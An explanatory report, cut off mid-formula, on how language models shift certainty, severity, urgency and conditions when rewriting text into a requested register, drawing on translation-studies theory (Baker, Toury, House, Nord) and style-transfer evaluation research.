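# How language models change meaning when they rewrite text to fit a register, and how to measure it

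## What is register, and how can a rewrite change meaning by following it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and produces new text in response to an instruction. People often paste in an email, a medical report or a research summary and ask the model for a version that is simpler, more formal or fit for a newspaper. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that writing is the most common work-related use of the chatbot. According to United Nations University, users in about two-thirds of writing requests want the chatbot to modify, edit or translate their own text rather than write something new.

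Most people who ask for a rewrite want the wording to change and the meaning to stay the same, but the two are hard to separate. Safety notices, news reports and radiology reports each have their own habits of expression, and a model that follows those habits may turn a mild warning into an alarming one, or a tentative finding into a firm one. How often this happens, and whether those habits are the cause, is only partly known. Researchers have directly measured changes of certainty in science news, but there is much less evidence about changes of alarm in warnings.

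In this report, the source is the text that someone gives the model, and the rewrite is the text that the model returns in the same language. The brief is the instruction that specifies the rewrite's purpose and what may change.

### Register and genre

A register is the way people use language in a particular kind of situation. The linguist Michael Halliday and two colleagues gave the classic account of it in 1964, which Hasan (2014) reviews in *Towards a paradigmatic description of context*. They distinguished register, which depends on what a speaker is using language for, from dialect, which depends on who is speaking. A person with one dialect therefore uses many registers in a day.

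Halliday and his colleagues classified registers along three dimensions. Field is what is going on, including the subject matter. Mode is the medium, mainly speech or writing, and the role language plays in the activity. Tenor is the relationship among the participants. Hasan recalls a stock example from the early literature, the doctor's "How are we today?" The field is a medical consultation, the mode is speech, and the tenor is the relationship between a professional and a patient. If the participants were two surgeons and the field and mode stayed the same, the change in tenor would make the phrase a joke.

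Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, tie register more closely to features one can count. They look for features that are common across many texts from a situation, then explain them by their function. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are addressing one another. News reports have few of these because the reporter isn't addressing a particular reader and her feelings are normally irrelevant. The registers differ in how often these features appear, so news reports still contain some pronouns, and conversation contains plenty of nouns. A cautious news story may therefore be unusual, but it is still a news story, and a rewriter doesn't have to remove the caution to fit the register.

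A genre is a recognised type of text with its own purpose and conventions, and people usually write it in a particular register. Biber and Conrad use "genre" to refer to the conventions that shape a complete text. These conventions may appear only once, often at the beginning or end, like the greeting and sign-off of a letter.

Register also involves meaning. Halliday's 1978 definition, the starting point for *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration*, describes a register as "the configuration of semantic resources" that members of a culture associate with a type of situation. On this view, a register includes what people typically mean as well as the words they use. Halliday also proposed that tenor, the relationship between writer and reader, tends to go with what he called interpersonal meaning. In Hasan's summary, this includes the speaker's assessment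 of possibilities, which words like "may", "probably" and "certainly" express. If a rewrite changes the relationship, say from an engineer addressing a colleague to a manufacturer addressing the public, the theory gives some reason to expect these words to change too. Support for the link is modest. Halliday stated it as a probability, based on pilot research, and Hasan complains that nobody examined it carefully afterwards.

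### The layers of meaning

A commitment is something in the source that its author can be held to: a fact, a number, a condition, or a degree of certainty, severity or urgency. Facts and numbers are the easiest to check. Conditions limit when or for whom a claim holds, and their loss is easy to miss because a sentence is usually still grammatical without them.

Certainty, severity and urgency are easy to confuse because all three can make a text sound more serious. Certainty is how sure the author is that something is or will be true, severity is how bad the outcome would be, and urgency is how soon somebody has to act. Someone who sees a tap dripping is certain of the leak, but it is minor and can wait. A gas smell may turn out to be nothing, but people should still leave the building at once. A rewriter who makes a text sound more serious can change any of the three without noticing which.

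Emotional tone is hard to classify as either style or commitment. "Style transfer" systems are meant to rewrite a text in a new style while preserving its meaning, and the researchers who build them have often treated positive or negative sentiment as a style. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, point out that sentiment is arguably closer to content. The same applies to alarm, since a dramatic adverb may be decoration or may be the reader's only evidence of how dangerous something is.

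A rewrite can also change what readers infer, even when it keeps every explicit fact. For example, most drivers who read "Inspect the brakes today" would suspect that the brakes are faulty, although the sentence contains no such claim.

### A constructed example

No model produced the following pair of texts. It is a constructed example, small enough to take apart completely.

Source: "The pump seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use. Check it monthly."

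Rewrite as a safety notice: "WARNING: The pump seal may leak dangerously. Inspect it immediately and at regular intervals."

| Change in the rewrite | Layer | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "WARNING:" | Tone, possibly severity | Identifies the genre; raises severity if readers take the label as a grade of danger |
| Drops "after 2,000 hours of use" | Number and condition | The leak now seems possible at any age of the seal |
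| Adds "dangerously" | Severity | Introduces a danger that is absent from the source |
| Replaces "Check" with "Inspect" | Style | Little or none |
| Adds "immediately" | Urgency | Turns routine maintenance into a demand for action now |
| Replaces "monthly" with "at regular intervals" | Number | Removes the schedule; an inspection once a year would comply |

The rewrite keeps the word "may", so it doesn't make a leak sound more certain than the source did. But it drops the condition, so "may leak" now applies even to a brand-new pump, whose owner will infer that something could be wrong today. The original was most useful to someone whose pump had run for 1,900 hours, and the rewrite omits the one figure that would have helped them.

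Not all the changes add alarm. "At regular intervals" is a common phrase in safety notices, but it is a weaker instruction than "monthly", even though the wording around it has become more alarming. Anyone who scored the rewrite only for alarm would miss this.

The brief called for a safety notice, so the heading is a licensed change, meaning one that the brief calls for or plainly permits. The other changes to commitments are not licensed, and the genre does not need them. "WARNING: The pump seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use. Inspect monthly." is just as easy to recognise as a safety notice, and it keeps the number, the condition and the schedule.

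Register-driven drift is an unlicensed change in a commitment, caused by the conventions of the register in which the text is rewritten. Comparing the source with the rewrite can show that an unlicensed change occurred, but not what caused it.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the changes have a consistent direction, that the direction depends on the register requested, and that commitments change as well as style. Each part could be false separately. The first would be false if safety notices came out milder than their sources as often as harsher. The second would be false if a model added the same urgency to a pump notice, a friendly email and an encyclopedia entry. The third would be false if only the headings and verbs changed while the 2,000 hours stayed in place, because the model would then have changed only the style, as requested.

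Translation scholars have long studied a similar tendency called normalization, the pull toward what is typical of the target language or genre. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this might happen in language models. Science journalism favours confident language and tends to remove hedges, while radiology reports have conventions for expressing graded uncertainty, and academic prose treats hedging as a norm. A model that learned these patterns in training might apply them to whatever it rewrites, however certain the source was. The paper's experiments do not establish this mechanism.

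The register hypothesis does not readily explain Belem and colleagues' own opening example. A radiologist had described extra space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. When the model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it attributed the space to the disease outright. This is certainty distortion, a difference between how certain the source sounds and how certain the rewrite sounds. But the task was a paraphrase, with no request for a new register, and by Belem and colleagues' account the radiologist's own register allows for doubt.

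### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that models move texts toward a common style whatever register the brief requests. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal narratives to three models from different companies and tracked 13 markers of style, including word length, contractions and first-person pronouns. Each marker moved in the same direction in all three models, whether the prompt was to "improve" the story or just "rewrite" it. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, found a similar flattening in small, older models that rewrite text to protect privacy. The rewrites largely kept the topic and content but were less personal and less persuasive. Neither experiment asked for a particular register, so they make a general shift in style plausible but don't show how much a request for, say, a safety notice would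 add to it or change its direction.

A second possible explanation is that the model is shortening the text. Qualifiers are easy to cut, so a model that shortens a text will drop "after 2,000 hours of use" whatever the genre. This would explain lost conditions and hedges, but not "dangerously" or "immediately", and the constructed notice is one word longer than its source. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation on real rewrites, using statistical controls for length and comparing texts of matched length. They found that length did not fully explain the distortion of certainty.

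The changes may also be random error. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional domains. Even the strongest of them corrupted an average of 25% of document content by the end, through sparse but severe errors. Random errors should go in both directions. For example, 2,000 hours might become 200 or 20,000, and a model might add a hedge as often as it removes one. Changes that consistently went in one direction would be evidence against this explanation. Belem and colleagues also reran their tests without randomness in the models' word choice, and distortion increased. Random word choice is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though a model could still misread a sentence the same way every time.

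Belem and colleagues also tested whether a model strengthens the claims it already treats as true. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's apparent belief in a claim and the change in certainty.

These causes can act together in a single sentence. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student essay. The student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. The reversal looks like a mistake, since it undercuts the conclusion it is supposed to support. The added condition may come from an expert's comments on the draft, which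 the model had also received. The deletion of "perhaps" could reflect a common model style, or the conventions of the newspaper opinion piece that the student was imitating. Deciding between these explanations takes more than one sentence; it requires many sources, each rewritten in several registers.

### Who is affected

In medicine, the readers are patients and clinicians. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, reviewed 38 studies and found a large benefit for lay readers, who rated the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 for understanding and the simplified ones at 4.04. The pooled rate was 7.2% for all errors and 0.9% for clinically significant ones, though the second figure comes from only two studies. These rates cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how often register-driven drift occurs. *Perceived communication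 quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists lost nuance and poorly conveyed uncertainty among the risks. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase in Belem and colleagues' example might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

Readers of science news face a less obvious version of the same problem, since they seldom see the original paper and cannot tell that a "may" has been left out.

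The wording of safety notices affects how recipients behave. The guidelines in *CrisiText* (2025), a dataset for training models to write emergency messages, draw on earlier research on crisis communication. They state that words describing the seriousness of an event increase people's sense of urgency, and that too many alerts make people less inclined to believe them. Evidence that models add unwarranted alarm is so far indirect. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested a weather assistant on 32 cases with no official alert in force. Under a neutral prompt, it raised some degree of alarm in 87.5% of them, but it was writing advice from weather data, not rewriting a source text.

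## What have translation scholars found about texts becoming more typical?

Translation scholars were studying the tendency toward typical language decades before people used chatbots to rewrite text. They have found it in many but not all collections of texts, and they disagree about what causes it. They have also documented an opposite tendency, toward the wording of the source. Most of their measurements concern vocabulary, grammar and sentence length, so they are better evidence about a rewrite's style than about its commitments.

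### Baker's universals

In 1993 the translation scholar Mona Baker proposed that translations share features, whatever languages the translator works between. She called these features universals of translation, and by her definition they could not result from interference from a particular language. Laviosa and Liu, in *Translation Universals*, trace the term to the Israeli scholar Gideon Toury, who was using it in the 1970s.

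Baker's main contribution was a method for comparing translations with texts originally written in the same language. The two collections, together called a comparable corpus, match in subject, period and length. If translated English consistently differs from other English, the difference is a candidate for a universal.

Her 1996 list had four candidates. Explicitation means spelling out what the source leaves implicit, as when a translator inserts "because" between two sentences that the original placed side by side. Simplification means using plainer language, such as a smaller vocabulary. Levelling out means that translations cluster in the middle of a range, so that their average sentence lengths, for example, vary less than those of original texts. Normalization means conforming to patterns typical of the target language, "even to the point of exaggerating them".

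A model that exaggerates a register's patterns overshoots, meaning that it moves past the average of human texts in that register. Suppose one in five safety notices written by people contains the word "immediately". A model has matched the register if one in five of its rewrites contains the word too, and has overshot if four in five do. Readers who checked only whether each rewrite sounded like a safety notice could easily miss the difference.

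Baker's categories overlap. Pym, in *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, points out that she lists normalized punctuation under both simplification and normalization. He also sees a conflict between levelling out and the other categories, since a text can't settle in the middle of a range while becoming ever simpler and more explicit. Sentence length is especially hard to interpret because simplification should shorten sentences and explicitation should lengthen them, so the average might stay the same even when a good deal of both has occurred.

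### Toury's two laws

By 1995 Toury preferred the term "laws", meaning tendencies whose strength depends on circumstances. Under his law of growing standardization, translators tend to replace what is distinctive in the source with more habitual options from the target language. Pym, for example, reports that when he uses an Australian expression such as "rarer than a blue-arsed fly" in his academic writing, translators either drop it or replace it with something standard.

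Under the law of interference, features of the source tend to carry over into the translation. This sometimes produces a phrase that no native writer would use. Interference can also be hard to see, because it may only make an ordinary feature of the target language more frequent than usual.

Standardization makes a translation resemble other texts in the target language, while interference makes it resemble its own source. A translator who renders Pym's fly word for word can't also replace it with a stock phrase. But both tendencies can affect the same text at different levels. Pym gives the example of translation memory software, which offers translators stored translations of earlier sentences. Translators who use it make their terminology more uniform but also keep more of the source's sentence structure.

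Pym worries that a scholar with two opposing laws could explain any result after the fact. Toury addressed this by attaching conditions to the laws. He expected more standardization in cultures where translations are marginal, and more interference where the source language has high prestige. He also expected the type of text to matter. A German translation of a haiku might keep features of the original, while one of a video-recorder manual would probably follow the conventions of German manuals.

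Researchers testing the register hypothesis also need to state in advance in which direction they expect a text to change when a model rewrites it as a safety notice or a radiology report. Otherwise, almost any change will seem to fit the hypothesis.

### What the corpus studies found

Dorothy Kenny studied how translators handle deliberately unusual language by comparing contemporary German literary texts with their English translations. She looked at creative words that occurred only once in the collection and unusual word combinations peculiar to one author. According to Laviosa and Liu, the translators normalized 44% of the creative words and 16% of the creative combinations, so they kept most of both.

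The outcome depended on how the translators understood their brief, and also on grammar. German lets writers form new words in ways that English does not, and puns are hard to translate. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect the limits of English more than a preference for ordinary wording. These limits don't apply to a model rewriting within one language, because it can reuse any word in the source.

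Italian computing texts provide a clearer case of normalization. Silvia Bernardini and Adriano Ferraresi counted the English loanwords in translations and in texts written directly in Italian. The translators used fewer than the original writers did, although interference from the English sources should have led them to use more. This looks like the exaggeration Baker described, since the translators avoided foreign words more strictly than was normal in the field.

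The influence of the source is easier to see in other collections. Anna Mauranen found that translated Finnish texts greatly underuse *toisaalta*, which roughly means "on the other hand" and has no exact English equivalent. Translators drawn to typical Finnish would use it at least as often as other writers do. They probably underuse it because nothing in the source prompts them to think of it. In translated Chinese, Richard Xiao and Guanrong Dai found support for explicitation and partial support for simplification, but none for normalization.

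A comparable corpus can reveal such differences but not where they came from. Chesterman, in *Hypotheses about translation universals*, therefore separates a translation's relation to its source from its relation to comparable texts in the target language. Hansen-Schirra, in *Between normalization and shining-through*, measures differences with a comparable corpus, then looks for explanations in a parallel corpus, which places each translation beside its source. "Shining-through" refers to traces of the source language that remain in a translation.

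### What editors do to a text

Rewriting within one language resembles editing more than translating, so studies of editors are especially relevant. Margherita Ulrych and Amanda Murphy proposed that the so-called universals of translation appear whenever someone reworks a text for a particular audience, including by editing it. If so, edited and translated texts should share these features.

Kruger, in *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language*, tested this idea on English translations from Afrikaans, edited English texts and unedited English texts. She measured signs of explicitation, normalization and simplification, and found almost no effect common to the translated and edited texts, though the translations did show an effect of their own. According to Bisiada, in *Universals of editing and translation*, Kruger attributed the lack of explicitation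 and simplification in editing to editors not having to produce a new text. A language model that rewrites a text does an editor's task, but it usually generates the whole text afresh, as a translator does.

In *The effects of editorial intervention*, Kruger compared edited, untranslated texts with their unedited versions, the closest human parallel to comparing a text with a model's rewrite of it. Editing had significant effects on features of explicitness, conventionality and simplicity. This is compatible with her other result, because editors can change such features without making a text look like a translation. Her finding also means that researchers, who mostly study published translations, may have credited translators with changes that editors made. Kruger called for a comparison of translations before and after revision.

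Bisiada made such a comparison in German. He compared 27 translated business articles, both as drafts and as edited and published in a magazine, with 27 articles that other authors had written in German for the same magazine.

| Measure | Draft translations | Edited translations | Edited German originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual words absent from a large reference collection, per 10,000 words | 4.8 | 4.4 | 18.5 |
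| Selected common three-word phrases, per 1,000 words | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Selected clauses with *dass* ("that"), per 10,000 words | 17.5 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary (higher means more varied) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

The translators' drafts already contained fewer unusual words, more stock phrases and more explicit *dass* clauses than articles written directly in German, and editing barely changed this. The translators were also far less inventive than the German writers, who coined words such as *Gedankenwerker* ("thought worker") and *Lächelanordnungen* ("orders to smile").

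Editors did shorten the sentences and make the vocabulary more varied. Both changes brought the translations closer to the original articles, but not past them. The shorter sentences also fit the magazine's style guide, which calls for simple language. A model that shortened sentences under a similar instruction would be doing what it was asked. *The editor's invisibility*, another comparison of draft and published German translations, reports that editors turned many nominalizations back into verbs, as an English editor might change "the reduction of costs" to "reducing costs".

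The evidence for normalization in these articles depends on the measure. Translators used the selected stock phrases more often, but when Bisiada measured how strongly words were associated in general, the original articles were more conventional at the looser thresholds. At the strictest threshold, the difference disappeared. He suggests that translation memories may have encouraged translators to reuse a small set of phrases. Two researchers who each used a different one of these methods to measure a model's rewrites could reach opposite conclusions about the same texts.

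### The dispute over universals

The linguist Juliane House denies that translation has universals. As Laviosa and Liu summarise her case, translation always involves a particular pair of languages, and a tendency in one direction need not appear in the other. Genre matters too, since translators of popular science into German tend to make texts more explicit, but translators of economic texts do so to a lesser degree. This difference counts against a universal, but one would expect it if genre conventions affected the result. House's objection is therefore compatible with the register hypothesis and even supports it slightly.

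Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, studied business texts translated in both directions between English and German. He identified by hand where the translation was more or less explicit than the source. He predicted that grammar or the communicative situation could explain every case, without assuming a tendency inherent in translation, and his findings largely supported this.

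One of his examples, taken from the linguist Monika Doherty, begins with the sentence "Theorists have tried two schemes." The German translator left out the theorists and added *bisher*, "so far". *Theoretiker* has negative connotations in German, and a literal translation would have sounded odd for other reasons too. The translator was solving a problem in this particular sentence, and the solution made it more explicit in one place and less explicit in another. A researcher who counted only additions would record this as explicitation.

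Pym criticizes Baker's method. Maeve Olohan and Baker had found that translated English more often includes the optional "that" in sentences such as "She said that she would come", and attributed this to subconscious explicitation. Pym notes that the equivalent word seems to be obligatory in nearly all the other languages he asked about, so the translators might simply have copied it from their source texts. Because Baker's comparable corpora don't include those texts, they can't show which explanation is right.

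Pym also explains both of Toury's laws by the translator's wish to reduce personal risk. A translator who is unsure can choose whatever sounds normal, or follow the source closely and let someone else take responsibility. Translators get little credit for successes and plenty of blame for mistakes, so caution is sensible, though Pym would expect bolder choices in advertising, where dull language may count against them. In some support of this view, Laviosa and Liu report that Kruger, in a later study of the optional "that", attributed its use in translations largely to avoiding risk rather than to transfer from the source language. Sandra Halverson has instead proposed a cognitive explanation, in which the most central items in a speaker's mental network exert a kind of gravitational pull.

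Maria Tymoczko makes a more philosophical objection, that the search for universal laws assumes a scientific objectivity that no observer has. Toury replied that he could not be completely objective either, but that this was no reason to stop trying.

Chesterman defends the research on more practical grounds. He treats a universal as a broad hypothesis that researchers should narrow, for example to certain genres or working conditions, when they find counter-evidence. De Sutter and Lefer, in *On the need for a new research agenda for corpus-based translation studies*, likewise want studies that consider several factors together. On this view, it matters little whether a tendency is called a "universal". House and Becher have good reasons to reject a single tendency inherent in all translation, but researchers still need to explain the recurring differences that Baker's method uncovered.

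### Machine translation and over-literal output

Translated text often differs recognisably from text originally written in the same language, and researchers call this kind of translated text translationese. It became a practical problem for people who test translation software. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, examined three years of test sets from a translation competition, covering 17 language directions. About half of the source texts were translations, and human judges generally gave the software higher scores on those than on original writing. In 2017, for instance, the best English-to-Turkish system scored 53.4 out of 100 overall, but 13.4 points lower on texts originally written in English.

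A likely reason is that translated sources are simpler and more standard, which makes them easier to translate. Tests of rewriting could have a similar problem. If the source texts are already typical of their register, perhaps because a model wrote them, the model being tested has less room to make them more typical, and researchers may underestimate how much it would change a more unusual text.

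*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often translate too literally. In Toury's terms this is interference, the opposite of the heavy normalization one might expect from models that have learned from so much native writing. The study tested models of the GPT-4 generation, now well behind the frontier, on translating 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three expert translators marked passages that were unnatural because they followed the source too closely. On average across all the models and prompts, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones had such problems in more than a fifth of the text.

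The researchers traced part of the problem to the training data. They sampled the human translations used to train one family of models to translate and found that over a third were substantially unnatural by the same standard. The models had apparently learned to stay close to the source when translating.

Asking for natural language in the prompt did not reliably help. In one comparison, it raised GPT-4's share of unnatural translations from 50% to 53%. But when GPT-4 translated first and then polished its own translation, the share fell from 43% to 25%. Both prompts had the same style requirements, so the difference came from framing the task as polishing. GPT-4 moved toward typical language when revising, even though it had stayed too close to the foreign source when translating.

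The polishing step is the more informative half of the experiment for studying rewriting. It changed the translation of one German phrase from "gain more quality of life" to "improve the quality of life", which is what most English speakers would write. In a sentence about a material that loses some of its hardness in strong heat, polishing changed the word order but kept both "somewhat" and "at high temperatures". A model can therefore make a sentence more typical without dropping a qualification. However, the drop from 43% to 25% measures only naturalness, not how often polishing preserved the commitments.

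### What carries over to same-language rewriting

Differences between languages explain much of what translators do, but they don't arise when the source and the rewrite are in the same language. When a model leaves out "after 2,000 hours of use", grammar can't be the reason, because the same words are available in the rewrite. Some of Becher's pragmatic explanations still apply, since new readers may need something spelled out that the original readers knew. Pym's account of risk is harder to apply to models, because it depends on people who expect to be blamed for their mistakes.

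Interference is milder within one language. A model may keep a chatty phrase in a formal notice, or follow the source's order when the new genre calls for a different one. The rewrite can be poor as a result, but it usually preserves the source's commitments. Rewrites that conform less to the register often look clumsy, so researchers who reward only natural style could end up favouring drift in meaning.

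The categories are still useful, as long as we ask whether each change affects a commitment. The examples below are constructed, and most use the earlier pump notice: "The pump seal may leak after 2,000 hours of use. Check it monthly."

| Tendency | Possible result | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitation | "Check it monthly, because a leak will damage the pump." | Adds a consequence that the source never mentions |
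| Simplification | "The pump seal may leak. Check it monthly." | Drops the condition |
| Normalization | "Inspect monthly." | None |
| Normalization | "Inspect at regular intervals." | Drops the schedule |
| Levelling out | Notices about a dripping tap and a gas leak sound equally serious | Makes one hazard seem worse or the other milder |
| Interference | "Check it monthly" stays in an otherwise formal notice | None |

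Normalization appears twice because the tendency to use stock phrases can be harmless in one sentence and harmful in another. Counting stock phrases, as Kruger and Bisiada did, would not distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

Chesterman's two comparisons carry over almost unchanged to model rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with its source shows which commitments have changed, and comparing many rewrites with human texts in the same register shows whether the model has matched the register or overshot it. Detecting levelling out also requires many sources that differ in severity. A model that made every notice moderately serious would make some more alarming and others less so, which could leave the average unchanged.

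## When is a change of tone part of the job, and when is it an error?

Someone who asks for a news story wants the conventions of news, and someone who asks for a warning presumably wants it to sound like one. If a model then makes the text firmer or more alarming, it has arguably succeeded, and counting the change as drift would penalise it for following instructions. Several translation theorists take a similar view and judge a text by how well it works for its new readers. Others have set limits on the changes that a text's purpose can justify.

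### Judging a text by its purpose

In 1964 the American linguist Eugene Nida proposed that a good translation has dynamic equivalence, meaning that its readers respond to it as the original readers responded to the source. The wording can change a great deal as long as the response stays the same. If an engineer reads about a minor fault without worrying, a notice that frightens the machine's owner fails Nida's test, even if it is worded like a typical notice.

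House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, objects that nobody has found a reliable way to measure whether readers respond to a translation as readers of the original do, and that attempts to do so largely ignored the source text. Her objection is strongest when the aim is to measure overall quality. Researchers could at least measure urgency by asking readers of both texts how soon they would act, but this would measure little else.

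Katharina Reiß classified texts by their main function. An informative text conveys facts, an expressive text is meant to have an aesthetic effect, and an operative text is meant to make readers do something. In *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014; German original 1984), Reiß and Vermeer illustrate the difference with a French saying, "Souvent femme varie" ("Woman often changes"). In a history book, the translator should convey the content. In a play by Victor Hugo, the verse matters too, and one German translation changes "often" to "every day". An advertisement for a wine that never changes needs a catchy line, so the German version drops the saying and alludes to Verdi's *Rigoletto* instead.

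Turning "often" into "every day" does no harm in a verse play, but it would be a serious mistake in a maintenance schedule. Safety notices are harder to classify because they have to both inform people and get them to act. A model that treated a notice as purely operative would choose the wording most likely to make people act.

Hans Vermeer gave purpose even more weight in his skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "purpose". Its highest rule is that a translation's purpose determines what the translator does, or, in the book's words, that "the end justifies the means". A translation must first suit its purpose, then make sense to its own readers, and only then agree with the source.

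One of the book's examples closely resembles added alarm. A medieval chronicle reports a comet that terrified people, who took it as a sign of war. Modern readers would just smile at the superstition. A translator who wanted to frighten them could replace the comet with a declaration of war by a foreign power, which would keep the fear but change the fact. Reiß and Vermeer say that translators today wouldn't do this, but only because it isn't customary.

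The purpose of a translation can also limit how much the translator may change. If a marketing agency wants to use a foreign advertising leaflet to sell a product, the translator may have to rewrite it from scratch. If a company wants the same leaflet translated to learn about a subcontractor's products, the translator must keep as much of the information as possible and can't radically revise the text.

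Skopos theory depends on a brief that makes the purpose clear. "Rewrite this as a safety notice" specifies a genre but gives little information about the purpose. The user may want people to act at once, or may only need a paragraph for the back of a manual. House complains that skopos theorists never define "function" precisely enough to show which wording it requires. The request justifies using the form of a warning, but it is weak evidence that the user wants the hazard described as greater than it is in the source.

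### Loyalty to authors and readers

Pym warned that a theory based on purpose could produce "mercenary experts" who work for any cause that pays. Christiane Nord accepts skopos theory but adds a limit she calls loyalty. In *Function plus Loyalty* (2007), she argues that translators are responsible to the author, the client and the readers, and that they may not betray one to serve another or reverse the author's intentions. She also considers it deceptive to depart from readers' expectations of what a translation is without telling them.

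Loyalty differs from fidelity, which is a resemblance between two texts. The Greek word *porneia* has many meanings in the New Testament, including prostitution, incest and marriage to a non-believer. A translator who always writes "fornication" is faithful to the surface of the text, but in Nord's view disloyal to St Paul, because readers will misunderstand what he asked people to do. The same can happen within one language. Radiologists write "unremarkable" when they see nothing abnormal, but a plain-language version that kept the word might puzzle a patient, while "normal" would reassure them.

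Nord also describes a case in which she and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, deliberately removed an uncertainty. A line in St John's Gospel can mean either that the darkness fails to understand the light or that it fails to overcome it. They chose the second meaning because lay readers can't decide between the two. But Nord requires translators to disclose and justify such a choice, for example in a footnote. A model that changes "possibly due to" to "due to" also removes an uncertainty, usually without a footnote or any research to support the choice.

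Loyalty doesn't always settle what to write, because authors and clients may want incompatible things. Nord says that respecting their expectations doesn't mean fulfilling all of them. It also matters whose text it is. People who ask a model to rewrite their own email are both author and client, and can approve any change they notice. But when a patient pastes a radiologist's report into a chatbot, the radiologist doesn't get to approve the changes.

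### House's method of comparison

House offers a procedure for finding the changes. The assessor first describes the source in terms of Halliday's field, tenor and mode, using features of its language as evidence. This includes how specialised the vocabulary is (field), the author's attitude to the subject (tenor) and how far the text involves its reader (mode). The assessor then identifies the genre and uses all of this to state the text's function. Finally, the assessor describes the translation in the same way and compares the two profiles.

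A mismatch in register is a covert error, because the sentence may look fine until someone compares the profiles. An overt error is a plain mistake, such as a wrong meaning, an omission, an addition or a grammatical error in the target language.

Suppose someone writes to a colleague, "This cleaning fluid can irritate your skin if you use it for a long time. I'd wear gloves for anything over ten minutes." A model turns this into a label: "CAUTION: Causes skin irritation. Wear gloves." The comparison for this constructed example looks like this:

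| Aspect | Source | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Using a cleaning fluid | The same | No change |
| Tenor: relationship | Advice to a colleague | Instruction to the public | Licensed by the request for a label |
| Tenor: author's attitude | The fluid "can" irritate skin | The fluid "causes" irritation | Unlicensed increase in certainty |
| Mode | Personal message | Printed label | Licensed by the request for a label |
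| Meaning | Irritation after long use; gloves for longer jobs | No limits on either | Unlicensed loss of conditions |

House's method needs adapting before it suits rewriting. She compares the translation's register with the source's, but a message rewritten as a label is supposed to change register. Assessors therefore need both of Chesterman's comparisons, checking the rewrite's style against the requested register and its commitments against the source.

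The other problem is that House includes the author's attitude in tenor. An assessor could then excuse the change from "can" to "causes" because the brief asks for a new tenor. To measure drift, we have to keep treating certainty as a commitment.

House also uses "overt" and "covert" for two kinds of translation, separately from her two kinds of error. An overt translation openly presents a text from another culture and stays close to the original's wording, register and genre, so that readers can "eavesdrop" on a text written for others. A covert translation reads like an original written for its new readers. It keeps the genre and function of the source, but the translator may change the wording and register to suit local conventions.

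House calls this adjustment a cultural filter. Studies have found that German and English speakers prefer different degrees of directness and explicitness, and a translator may allow for this. But House wants such changes to rest on research rather than intuition, and she assumes by default that no change is necessary. The same standard would be useful when rewriting text to fit a register. A rewriter who adds "immediately" because notices often contain it would first need evidence that readers take the instruction too lightly without it.

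House's framework partly supports the view that a shift toward the genre is success. When a text is given a new purpose, she calls it a version rather than a translation, and her examples include popular accounts of specialist works. Many model rewrites are versions in this sense, so they shouldn't be expected to match their sources in every respect. But House also describes versions as "freed" from the original, which goes too far for a simplified medical report, because patients read it to find out what the radiologist concluded.

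Register-driven drift is closer to what she calls a covert version, in which the translator tries to preserve the function of the source but applies the cultural filter without good reason.

### Measuring content when the style should change

Researchers who build style-transfer systems usually score a rewrite on whether the style changed, whether the rest of the content survived and whether the text is fluent. Many check the content by measuring how similar the rewrite is to the source. A rewrite can then lose points for changing the style as requested, while one that changes almost nothing scores well on this measure.

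Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, argue that a measure of content must account for the requested style. The paper's first version, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, describes a test set of 500 examples covering six tasks, such as making a headline catchier or an email more polite. Each source text has two rewrites. One changes the style heavily and is meant to keep the content, and the other changes the style less but contains a deliberate error. Three people rated every example.

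On older collections of system output, BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of content preservation. On the new test set, this fell to 0.11. The correlation for the language model Llama 3, which was given the requested style along with the two texts, rose from 0.64 to 0.82. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the successful rewrites in the older collections happened to resemble their sources. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, 2025) also found that evaluation by language models gives better insight than the existing measures.

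However, taking style into account can excuse too much. In one example, the task is to make a headline more positive. The headline is about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch, and the rewrite meant to preserve its content says that they "strengthen important ties over lunch". The source mentions only a meal, so someone measuring commitments would count the claim about diplomacy as an addition.

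The measure that Pauli and colleagues propose could have a similar weakness. For each word of the rewrite, a language model estimates how probable the word would be if the task were to repeat the source, to paraphrase it or to rewrite it in the requested style. The content score uses the highest of the three probabilities:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_repeat, p_paraphrase, p_style)

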